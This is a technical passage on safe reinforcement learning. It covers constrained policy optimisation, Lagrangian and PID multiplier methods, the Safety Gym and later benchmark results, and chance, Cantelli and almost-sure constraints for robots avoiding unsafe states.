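CPO then runs a line search on whichever step it calculated, shortening the step until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence satisfy their limits. The search estimates both directly from samples, without the linear and quadratic approximations used to calculate the step. Because the samples come from episodes collected before the update, the search cannot detect an error in the surrogate itself.

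Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. A second network learns to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. CPO adds this probability to the cost and applies the budget to the total. The agent then incurs cost for approaching unsafe states as well as for entering them, so it gets a more frequent signal when unsafe steps are rare.

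### What the guarantee limits

A standard inequality says that the average of $D_{TV}$ is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ when the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$. The surrogate constraint keeps the first two terms of the cost bound to $d$ or less, so if CPO solves its update exactly, the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The excess does not build up from one update to the next, because the bound starts from $d$ each time and not from the previous policy's cost. But it can be enormous. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the second term is

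$$\frac{0.1414\times0.99}{0.0001}\,\varepsilon\approx1{,}400\,\varepsilon.$$

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The bound therefore gives no information once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.07. A new policy reaches that level if, in a single state, it is 7 percentage points more likely to cause one immediate extra unsafe step. The 2017 experiments used $\gamma=0.995$, where the slack is about $5{,}600\,\varepsilon$ and the largest possible cost is 200. Reducing the slack by a factor of 100 would require a $\delta$ 10,000 times smaller.

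The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem because it uses samples and approximations, and the bound does not cover recovery steps. The theorem is stronger evidence that small policy changes cause small errors than that a particular robot will stay within its limit on harm.

Achiam and colleagues call the formula a bound on "worst-case constraint violation". The worst case here is the largest possible error in predicting an expected cost. The bound does not depend on the cost of the worst episode, because $J_C$ is an average over episodes and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum over states of an average over what might happen next.

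The two corridors from the discussion of occupancy measures both have an undiscounted expected cost of 25, the first from 25 unsafe steps every time and the second from a 2.5% chance of 1,000 unsafe steps. With discounting at $\gamma=0.99$, the expected cost is about 22 for the first corridor, if the unsafe steps come at the start, and about 2.5 for the second. Given a discounted budget of 10, a perfect version of CPO would therefore rule out the first corridor and allow the second, despite its rare disasters.

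### Lagrangian training and its oscillations

Lagrangian training is simpler. The agent takes a step to increase $J(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$, measures the average cost of its recent episodes, and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+K(\hat J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the measured cost and $K$ is a learning rate. If cost is over budget, the price goes up, and if it is under budget, the price comes down.

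The zero duality gap in CMDPs gives reason to expect that a suitable multiplier $\lambda$ exists, but training still has to find it, and the right multiplier may not determine the right policy. In the earlier example of a safe option (reward and cost 0) and a risky one (reward 100, cost 1,000), with a budget of 25, the optimal multiplier was 0.1. Suppose the agent fully optimises its policy after every change in $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is just below 0.1, the agent always takes the risky option, so the cost is 1,000 and $\lambda$ rises by $975K$. The agent then always takes the safe option, and $\lambda$ falls by only $25K$ per update, so it takes 39 updates to return to its earlier value.

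The average cost over the cycle of 40 updates is exactly 25, but none of the 40 policies is the optimal one, which takes the risk 2.5% of the time. If the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, that policy either earns nothing or costs 40 times the budget.

A neural network changes gradually, so its average cost tends to swing back and forth instead of jumping. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the swings to the fact that the multiplier $\lambda$ is a running total of past violations. If the average cost is 45 for ten updates, with a budget of 25 and $K=0.01$, the multiplier rises by 2. When the cost falls back to 25, the multiplier is at its peak and keeps pushing the cost down. It starts to fall only once the cost is under budget, and by the time it is low enough, the agent may have gone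 back to pursuing reward at the expense of safety.

A smaller $K$ makes the multiplier respond more slowly, so violations last longer. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods nevertheless tend to assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that this slow adjustment allows many policies to exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

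### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method on two kinds of simulated task. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running quickly around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip. For the simplest robot, the circle had a radius of 15 and the strip was 5 wide, so the agent had to give up most of the circle. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

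They used a point mass with two controls, a four-legged "ant" with eight and a simple humanoid with ten, and trained every combination except the humanoid in Gather. Budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10. The Lagrangian method had the same trust-region steps as CPO, so the main difference was that it carried its multiplier over from one update to the next. The researchers ran each point-mass task with five random seeds and the others with ten. (A seed sets the random numbers for a training run, including the network's initial weights.)

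CPO kept the average cost close to the budget in all five tasks, and almost exactly on it in the two point-mass tasks. The Lagrangian method usually ended within budget, but its cost could spike during training. In Ant-Circle, the cost stayed roughly within budget until the ant learned to run, at around update 350, and then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks, but could substantially reduce the reward.

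Most of these comparisons measured the shaped cost, which includes the predicted probability of danger, because the algorithms constrained that cost. In a separate test on the true cost, CPO without shaping slightly exceeded the budget, and shaping removed almost all of the excess.

The point-mass version of Gather had a budget of 0.1 bombs per 15-step episode. This limit on the mean also limits how often harm occurs, since at most about 11% of episodes could involve a bomb, even after allowing for discounting. In Circle, the ant had a budget of 10 per 500-step episode, and a policy could meet that limit on the mean while occasionally spending a long time outside the strip.

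The experiments also compared CPO with training on a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50 per unit of cost. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 produced policies that earned high reward at very high cost. With a penalty of 5, the agent avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. From these two results, a designer could conclude only that any useful penalty lay between 1 and 5. With CPO, the designer set a cost limit instead, and the algorithm calculated the penalty at each update.

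### The Safety Gym baselines

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested the same kinds of method on Safety Gym and got nearly the opposite result. Their benchmark combines three robots with three tasks:

- Point is the simple two-motor robot described earlier, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each.
- In Goal the robot has to reach a marked area, in Button it has to press the right button, and in Push it has to move a box to a marked area.

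Each of the nine combinations has a version with no hazards and two constrained versions, the second more crowded than the first, for a total of 18 constrained environments. Depending on the task, the robot must avoid hazardous patches, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

The researchers used their budget of 25 and trained each algorithm three times in each environment, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. They tested CPO and two standard algorithms that ignore cost. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) uses the same KL limit as CPO, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) discourages large policy changes by simpler means. Adding a learned multiplier to each gives TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

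To average over different environments, the researchers divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO. A normalised return of 0.5 means half of PPO's return. The normalised violation is the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds the budget, divided by the same amount for PPO. If the budget were 25 and PPO had an average episode cost of 75, its excess would be 50. A normalised violation of 0.593 would then mean an excess of about 30, or an average cost of about 55.

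| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |

CPO kept most of the reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. Ray and colleagues judged that CPO did poorly because they rank any agent that exceeds the budget below any agent that meets it.

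These averages combine very different results for different robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return with a violation of 0.014. With Doggo, TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.054 and PPO-Lagrangian's was zero, even though ordinary PPO learned to walk without difficulty. CPO's violation with Doggo was 1.065, slightly worse than that of PPO, which ignored cost.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the 2017 paper. They attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors, and infer that Safety Gym is harder than earlier test tasks. Unfamiliarity with CPO is an unlikely cause, since Achiam was an author of both papers. However, their version of CPO left out cost shaping, which had nearly eliminated the excess in 2017, and they did not test how much difference this made. They also tuned each class of algorithm by hand, and warn that the results may not show any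 of them at its best.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, by Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), identifies three sources of error in CPO: the limited sample of episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. But Lagrangian methods also work from limited samples, and they still met the cost limit on Safety Gym. One plausible reason is that their multiplier accumulates. If an approximation error keeps the cost at 40, above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the cost comes down. CPO starts afresh at every update, so if it always underestimates the cost, it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

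Results for FOCOPS, which Zhang and colleagues propose as an alternative, are consistent with this explanation. FOCOPS first finds the best update without regard to what the network can represent, then fits the network to that update, which avoids the second and third errors. It has the same theoretical bound as CPO, but it gradually adjusts the weight it gives to cost, much as a Lagrangian method does. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on simulated robots, it performed better than CPO.

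### A controller for the multiplier

Control engineers have long known how to reduce oscillations like those in Lagrangian training. A controller that responds only to the running total of past errors is an integral controller, and Stooke and colleagues observe that the usual multiplier update has exactly this form. Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its rate of change. After each batch of episodes, it calculates

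$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P(\hat J_C-d)+K_I I+K_D\max(0,\hat J_C-\hat J_C^{\text{prev}})\big),$$

where $I$ is the running total of violations, which cannot fall below zero, and $\hat J_C^{\text{prev}}$ is the cost of the previous batch.

The proportional term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds its limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still within the limit, but does nothing while it is decreasing. The integral term is still necessary because the other two are zero when the cost settles at the limit, and keeping it there usually requires a positive multiplier. Setting $K_P=K_D=0$ gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

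A large multiplier could also make the policy's update steps too big. To prevent this, the researchers divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, which leaves the balance between reward and cost unchanged.

The ordinary Lagrangian method produced oscillations or slow-settling overshoots in most Safety Gym environments. In an environment where the Doggo robot has to press buttons, adding the proportional term removed the oscillations at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. A faster integral term could also remove them, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes, and the agent learned less about the task. With proportional control, the agent could earn high reward with fewer violations during training than under any setting of the ordinary method. The derivative term, tested separately, prevented the cost from overshooting the budget at all.

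Rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient also made the controller easier to tune. Without this change, if a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the right Lagrange multiplier also grows tenfold, and the controller's settings no longer suit the problem. After rescaling, training was almost identical when rewards were ten times larger or smaller.

All of these improvements concern the average cost of each batch of episodes. Stooke and colleagues measure violations by adding up the amounts by which this average exceeds the budget, so a run whose average stays at 25 gets a perfect score however much individual episodes vary.

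*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, includes figures on that variation. On a task where a car-like robot has to reach a goal, the PID method had a lower average episode cost during training (13.7) than TRPO-Lagrangian (16.7) or CPO (16.8). But 1% of its episodes had a cost of 83 or more, compared with thresholds of 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 73 for CPO and 68 for an agent trained without any constraint. These thresholds depend on rare episodes, so their differences may be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that controlling the mean better shortened the tail. The researchers also found no significant difference in performance between the PID and ordinary Lagrangian methods, despite considerable tuning.

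### What benchmarks found in 2025 and 2026

CPO and Lagrangian methods are still standard baselines. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) applies them to practical planning problems from operations research, and *CSPO* (2026) includes CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID method among its baselines on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent test in *CRAX*, a benchmark that speeds up training by running the simulator on a graphics processor. They trained agents for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds each, and counted a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25. They did not test CPO. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, FOCOPS in 83% and the PID method in 79%.

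The safest method rarely earned the highest reward. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward of any safe method in only two of the 24 combinations, the PID method in one, FOCOPS in six and P3O in eight. P3O, which increases a penalty when the policy exceeds the budget, was safe in only 71% of the combinations. PPO with a fixed penalty equal to the cost was safe in 88% of the easiest tasks but only 25% of the hardest.

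Reward rankings also depended on settings unrelated to safety. On a box-pushing task, reducing PPO's limit on policy changes from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, putting all three ahead of FOCOPS. Safety was less sensitive for PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method and FOCOPS, whose costs stayed close to the budget across most settings.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how many seeds a fair comparison needs. With three seeds, the number used for Safety Gym in 2019, the 95% confidence interval for a typical final score extended about 40% either side of the mean. With five seeds it extended 22%, and adding more narrowed it only slightly. This is reason to distrust small differences in individual Safety Gym environments. The gap in violations between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is more reliable, because it is very large and combines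 54 training runs per algorithm.

Other recent results are less favourable to Lagrangian methods. In *SteinGate* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit during training on Safety Gymnasium tasks, while CPO earned relatively high returns with costs close to or above the limit. Most of the average costs that Tetteh and Fleming measured were also over budget. *SteinGate* promotes a rival method, and its figures cover all of training, whereas the CRAX percentages above describe the final policies. Even so, a designer cannot assume that a Lagrangian method will meet its budget on a new task.

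Changes in the environment create further problems. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots that lost or regained a leg every million steps, with a limit on their average number of speeding violations. They report that existing methods generally failed to maintain safety while preserving what the robots had learned under earlier conditions.

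Some researchers have tried to get stricter safety from the same algorithms by reducing the budget. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets it to zero for CPO, the Lagrangian methods and the PID method, to rule out all unsafe steps. The multiplier update then becomes $\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+K\hat J_C$. Since the cost is never negative, the multiplier never decreases, so unsafe behavior early in training keeps it high even after the agent has become safe.

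## Chance constraints and almost-sure constraints

Cutting the average budget to zero is one way to demand stricter safety. A designer can also keep a positive budget and change the quantity it limits. A chance constraint limits how often the episode cost may exceed a threshold $k$:

$$\Pr(C(\tau)>k)\le\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerance, the largest share of episodes that may exceed the threshold. It is unrelated to the $\delta$ in CPO, which is the trust-region size. In finance, the same condition is a limit on value at risk, the lowest level that costs exceed in at most a share $\delta$ of cases.

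A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe state during an episode, where $U$ is the set of such states:

$$\Pr(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t)\le\delta.$$

A stepwise almost-sure constraint allows no exceptions. The cost of each step must stay within a limit $\xi$ with probability one:

$$\Pr(c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi)=1\quad\text{for every}\ t.$$

An almost-sure constraint can also apply to the whole episode, $\Pr(C(\tau)\le d)=1$. The robot may then take some unsafe steps, but never more than the budget allows.

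The table applies these limits to Policies A and B, and to a third policy that costs 26 in every episode.

| Limit | Policy A (always 25) | Policy B (1,000 in 2.5% of episodes, otherwise 0) | Always 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Cost above 25 in at most 5% of episodes | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Any unsafe step in at most 5% of episodes | Fails | Meets | Fails |
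| Cost never above 25 | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| No unsafe step, ever | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The second row shows the main weakness of a chance constraint, which is that it limits how often episodes exceed the threshold but not by how much. Policy B meets the constraint even though its bad episodes have 40 times the threshold cost, while a policy that is always one step over fails at any tolerance below 100%. B would still meet it if its bad episodes were ten times longer and had ten times the cost.

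The result also depends on the tolerance. If the tolerance is lowered from 5% to 2%, Policy B fails and Policy A still passes, so a chance constraint can distinguish two policies that the average cannot. A designer who cares about severity could add a second constraint, such as allowing a cost above 500 in at most 0.1% of episodes.

### Training on a probability

In principle, an agent can treat a chance constraint as an ordinary CMDP constraint. It records a single cost of 1 at the end of each episode whose total cost exceeded the threshold, so the expected value of this new cost is the probability of exceeding the threshold, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's work. The state must include the running cost, because otherwise the agent cannot tell how close it is to the threshold.

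Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train on the probability itself. Their algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating a multiplier, just as a Lagrangian method does for average cost. Only the gradient is different. If $F$ is the event that an episode fails, and $\mathbf 1_F$ is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, then

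$$\nabla_\theta\Pr(F)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1_F\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

Each failed episode makes the agent less likely to repeat any action it took in that episode. Safe episodes add nothing to the sum.

This makes learning slow when failures are rare. If 2% of episodes fail, a batch of 100 contains two failures on average, and 13% of batches contain none. The typical error in the estimated probability is then 70% of its true value. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the variance of both the estimate and its gradient, relative to their size, grows in proportion to $1/(pN)$, where $p$ is the failure probability and $N$ is the number of episodes, so the agent learns less from each batch about how to keep the policy safe as failures become rarer.

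In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) cover the direct probability constraint in their theory, but it tended to stall learning when they trained a humanoid robot and a small drone. They think this may be because failures give such a sparse signal. They used a cost that adds up over steps instead.

### Replacing a probability with an expected count

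The usual replacement for a joint chance constraint comes from the union bound. Let $N_U$ be the number of steps the robot spends in unsafe states during an episode. If it never enters one, $N_U=0$. If it does, $N_U$ is at least 1. So the indicator of "at least one unsafe step" is never larger than $N_U$, and taking expectations gives

$$\Pr(N_U\ge1)\le\mathbb{E}[N_U]=\sum_t\Pr(s_t\in U).$$

Limiting the expected count to $\delta$ therefore enforces the joint chance constraint, provided the count is undiscounted. CPO or a Lagrangian method can impose this limit because the count is an ordinary cumulative cost. Wachi and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, trace this use of the bound to a 2015 paper by Ono and co-authors on planning for space robots.

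The bound can be very loose. Suppose a robot enters a hazard in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps each time. The expected count is $0.01\times50=0.5$, which is 50 times the true probability. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[N_U]=\Pr(N_U\ge1)\times\mathbb{E}[N_U\mid N_U\ge1],$$

so the bound overstates the probability by a factor equal to the average length of stay. A designer who wanted to allow entry in 1% of episodes, and set a budget of 0.01 on the count, would reject this policy. With 50-step stays, the robot could enter a hazard in only 1 episode in 5,000.

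Ending the episode at the first unsafe step removes the slack. Counting only the first unsafe step would also remove it, but the robot would then have no safety reason to leave a hazard after entering it.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the requirement to stay in a safe set with high probability, so that standard policy gradients can be used to train the policy. The relaxed problem keeps the safety guarantee in episodic tasks, and up to a chosen time horizon in tasks that continue indefinitely.

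Mestres and colleagues build on that result. For an episode of $T+1$ steps, they use the cost

$$c_t=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{\delta}{T+1}&\text{if the robot is in an unsafe state,}\\[2mm]-\dfrac{\delta}{T+1}&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and require the expected total to be at most zero. Adding up the terms shows that this is the union bound again. The total is $N_U-\delta$, so the requirement is $\mathbb{E}[N_U]\le\delta$. The humanoid's policy acted 50 times a second in 10-second episodes, with a tolerance of 0.1. Each safe step therefore earned a credit of 0.0002, and one unsafe step used up the credit from about ten whole episodes.

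The experiments used a smoothed version of this cost, in which the credit shrinks to zero as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original, so a policy that meets the limit still satisfies the probability constraint. The smoothed cost also rises before the robot leaves the safe set, much like the shaped cost in the original version of CPO.

Their algorithm calculates an ordinary PPO step and accepts it if it satisfies a condition designed to keep the expected cost within its limit. Otherwise, it moves in the closest direction that satisfies the condition. On a squatting task, where the humanoid's base had to stay at least 0.4 metres above the ground, the method was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, with very similar performance. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only when the researchers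 chose the right penalty.

The policies also worked on real machines without further training. The drone, trained with a tolerance of 0.05, avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. The researchers trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which they found worked better than no discounting, and their theorem includes a correction for it. For 500 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the corrected upper limit on the probability of failure is about 3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that the experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions, so the evidence for these robots' safety is mostly experimental.

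### Using the mean and variance

The union bound applies to the probability of entering an unsafe state. For a limit on the probability of a high episode cost, Markov's inequality gives a bound from the mean alone. Tangri and Calliess use the variance as well, through Cantelli's inequality. If the episode cost has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then for any $x>0$

$$\Pr(C-\mu\ge x)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+x^2}.$$

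Setting $x=k-\mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ gives

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\le k.$$

Any policy that satisfies this condition exceeds $k$ in at most a share $\delta$ of episodes, whatever the shape of its cost distribution.

Policy A has no variance, so its left-hand side is 25 and the policy passes. Policy B has a standard deviation of about 156. At a 5% tolerance the square root is 4.36, so the left-hand side is $25+156\times4.36\approx705$. Policy B therefore fails Cantelli's condition at any threshold below about 705, even though it exceeds 25 in only 2.5% of episodes and meets the chance constraint.

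This is a large error for an approximation to the chance constraint. But Cantelli's condition also limits how costly the bad episodes can be, which the chance constraint does not, because the variance depends on their cost. Take a policy with no cost in 97.5% of episodes and a cost of $y$ in the rest. It satisfies the chance constraint at 25 for any $y$, but satisfies Cantelli's condition only up to $y\approx35$. A designer who worries about 1,000-step stays in a hazard may therefore prefer Cantelli's condition despite the error.

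To train with the variance, the agent needs to express the squared episode cost as a sum over steps. Let $y_t$ be the cost so far. Without discounting, a step of cost $c_t$ raises the square from $y_t^2$ to $(y_t+c_t)^2$, an increase of

$$c_t^2+2y_tc_t.$$

The first unsafe step of an episode adds 1 to the square, the 25th adds 49 and the 1,000th adds 1,999. This increase depends on the running cost $y_t$, so Tangri and Calliess add $y_t$ to the state. They can then use CPO's method with a second constraint for the variance. They call the resulting algorithm Canary.

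Its advantage is that every episode with a non-zero cost contributes to the estimate, not just those above the threshold. The relative variance is proportional to $1/(fN)$, where $f$ is the share of episodes with non-zero cost. This helps a great deal if most episodes have some cost, but it would not help with Policy B, where only the disasters do.

The experiments covered three tasks, with a tolerance of 2% and 30 seeds per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forwards on a limited battery, and the cost is the energy it uses. PointGoal is a version of the Safety Gym task. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid and incurs a cost each time it visits an icy tile. The baselines included CVaR-CPO, which limits the average cost of the worst episodes, and CPO with the direct probability constraint. The results are averages over the second half of training.

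| Task and cost threshold | Method | Episodes over threshold | Seeds within the 2% tolerance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, 150 | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPO, direct | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal, 100 | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO, direct | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
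| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPO, direct | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but 8 of its 90 runs settled above the tolerance. It earned less reward than CVaR-CPO on every task, and on PointGoal its runs were no less likely than CVaR-CPO's to settle above the tolerance. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 69 on PointGoal and 1,321 on EcoAnt, but it exceeded the threshold in more than half of episodes on both.

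The slack in Cantelli's inequality explains part of this success. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary run ended up violating its Cantelli condition, but most still met the chance constraint because the condition is much stricter. Canary's theoretical limit on violations during training does not explain the result, because that limit grows without bound as the cost discount factor approaches 1, and the experiments used undiscounted costs.

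A less cautious alternative is to assume that episode costs are normally distributed, which gives a much tighter estimate from the same mean and variance. When Tangri and Calliess checked this assumption on the trained policies, it predicted violations on EcoAnt in about one episode in a billion. The actual rate was roughly two million times higher.

### How the formulations relate

Wachi and colleagues set out to organise these limits. Their survey lists seven formulations, and calls one "transformable" into another if any constraint of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind that permits exactly the same policies. They prove three results:

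- Limits on expected cumulative cost, and on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, are transformable into limits on the expected cost of each step, where the limit can vary from step to step.
- With no discounting, the expected-cost family gives a conservative approximation to the joint chance constraint, through the union bound.
- Almost-sure limits on cumulative cost, and on each step with a fixed threshold, are transformable into almost-sure limits on each step with a varying threshold.

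The first and third results use the same device. Let $\eta_t$ be the budget left at step $t$, starting from $\eta_0=d$. After each step,

$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c_t}{\gamma},$$

where dividing by $\gamma$ keeps the remaining budget on the same scale as a cost at the next step. Costs are never negative, so once the budget is overspent it stays overspent. The total is therefore within budget exactly when each step's cost is no more than the budget left at that step.

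This works well for almost-sure constraints, because the agent can compute the current threshold at each step from the costs it has incurred so far. For expected costs, the proof (Lemma 2 in the survey) sets the threshold for step $t$ at $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$, the average remaining budget under the policy $\pi$, so the thresholds depend on the same policy they are used to evaluate.

Suppose total harm over two steps may not exceed 1, with no discounting. A policy that causes harm of 1 and then 0 meets this limit, as does one that causes 0 and then 1. Fixed thresholds that allow both policies must be at least 1 at each step, but they then also allow a policy that causes harm of 1 at both steps. Fixed thresholds therefore cannot reproduce the original constraint, and the claim that the stepwise form is more general holds only if the thresholds can change with the policy.

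The stepwise form gives the designer no more information about the tail either. If Policy A chooses its 25 unsafe steps at random, it has the same expected cost as Policy B at every step, so any limit on those expected costs allows both policies or rules out both.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the remaining budget to train agents under almost-sure constraints. They motivate such constraints with the example of landing an aircraft, where a 99% chance of landing safely may not be enough.

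The method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone. First, the agent observes the remaining budget $z_t$ along with the ordinary state. Second, the reward changes once the budget runs out:

$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases}r_t&\text{if}\ z_t\ge0,\\-n&\text{if}\ z_t<0,\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large penalty. The constraint has disappeared, and any standard algorithm can train on the new problem. With a budget of 25, the robot in PointGoal1 could cut across the edge of a hazard early in an episode, but it would learn to keep well away after 24 unsafe steps. A policy that sees only the robot's position and speed cannot make this distinction.

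Sootla and colleagues prove that if $n$ were infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty would stay within budget with probability one. They also prove that the optimal values for finite $n$ approach those of the infinite problem as $n$ grows. For any finite $n$, though, the agent can accept a small risk of breaking the budget in exchange for more reward. If breaking the budget brings total penalties of 10,000, a shortcut that earns 1 extra unit of reward and breaks the budget once in 100,000 episodes is worth taking, because its expected penalty is only 0.1.

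The theorem also assumes that some policy has a finite penalty. If a wheel slip can hold the robot in a hazard for 26 steps whatever the robot does, no policy keeps the cost at 25 or below with probability one. An almost-sure constraint makes sense only when the possible disturbances are limited.

The first experiments used a pendulum that the agent had to swing upright while avoiding a range of angles, with a budget of 30. Sootla and colleagues applied their method to PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic, and tested policies from five seeds on 100 episodes. None of these episodes went over budget, while Lagrangian methods and CPO both produced episodes that did. The researchers describe their policies as safe with probability one, but a test of this kind cannot establish that. Even 500 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

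In a second task, balancing a double pendulum, doing well at the task tended to incur more cost. CPO and the Lagrangian method met the budget of 40 on average by pursuing reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Some of their episodes were as unsafe as those of an agent with no constraint. The task has no randomness after the start, so the variation came entirely from the starting position. The method that includes the remaining budget in the state performed best overall.

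Without the penalty, the agent behaved like an unconstrained one. Without the remaining budget in the state, the double-pendulum agent became too cautious and left much of its budget unused, which substantially reduced its performance. In theory, the penalty $n$ should be as large as possible. In the experiments, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it slightly, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

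A policy can also adapt to a new budget without retraining, because the budget is the starting value of $z$. Policies trained on budgets chosen at random between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60.

On Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes still went over budget, and in a few others the robot gave up on the task to stay safe. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward on average but regularly broke the limit. The method is considerably safer than they are, but it only approximates the almost-sure problem, so the trained robots can still break the limit. It also doesn't prevent violations during training, because the agent has to exceed its budget to discover the penalty.

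### Checking each action before it happens

Preventing violations while the agent is still learning requires blocking dangerous actions before the agent takes them. This depends on knowledge that the methods above do not need.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study the stepwise almost-sure constraint with a varying threshold. Their algorithm, MASE, keeps an estimate $\mu(s,a)$ of the cost of each action and a margin of error $\Gamma(s,a)$. The agent may choose only actions for which

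$$\mu(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\le b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is the current threshold. If the true cost lies within the margin of error, every such action is safe.

Sometimes every available action exceeds the threshold, for example when the threshold is 0.1 and each action has a cost of 0.5. MASE then makes an emergency stop, which returns the agent to its starting state, and penalises the action that led to this situation. The penalty is smaller when the cost estimates are less precise, because early in training the agent may stop even though a safe action is available.

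Wachi and colleagues report better performance than existing methods on a grid world and Safety Gym, with no violations even during training. Their guarantee holds with high probability if the cost function is regular enough to estimate from experience, the best policy stays below the threshold by some margin, and the emergency stop always works. The last condition may well hold for a laboratory robot with a stop button, but it does not hold for an aircraft in flight. They acknowledge that a stop that needs human help may be too expensive in hazardous places, and suggest that the agent would then have to learn to return to safety by itself.

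MASE has been described as a form of shielding. A shield is a separate program that checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks or replaces those that could break a safety rule. Designers often write the rule, such as "never enter the loading bay while the door is closing", in a formal language. To identify actions that could lead to a violation later, the shield needs a model of the parts of the world that matter for the rule, but not of the whole task.

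A safety layer sits between the policy and the motors and changes a proposed action as little as possible to keep the next step's cost within its limit. In its simplest form, it needs only an estimate of how the action affects that cost, and it can learn this estimate from earlier data. But looking one step ahead is often not enough. A fast-moving robot may be safe now and after the next step but already unable to brake in time to avoid a collision.

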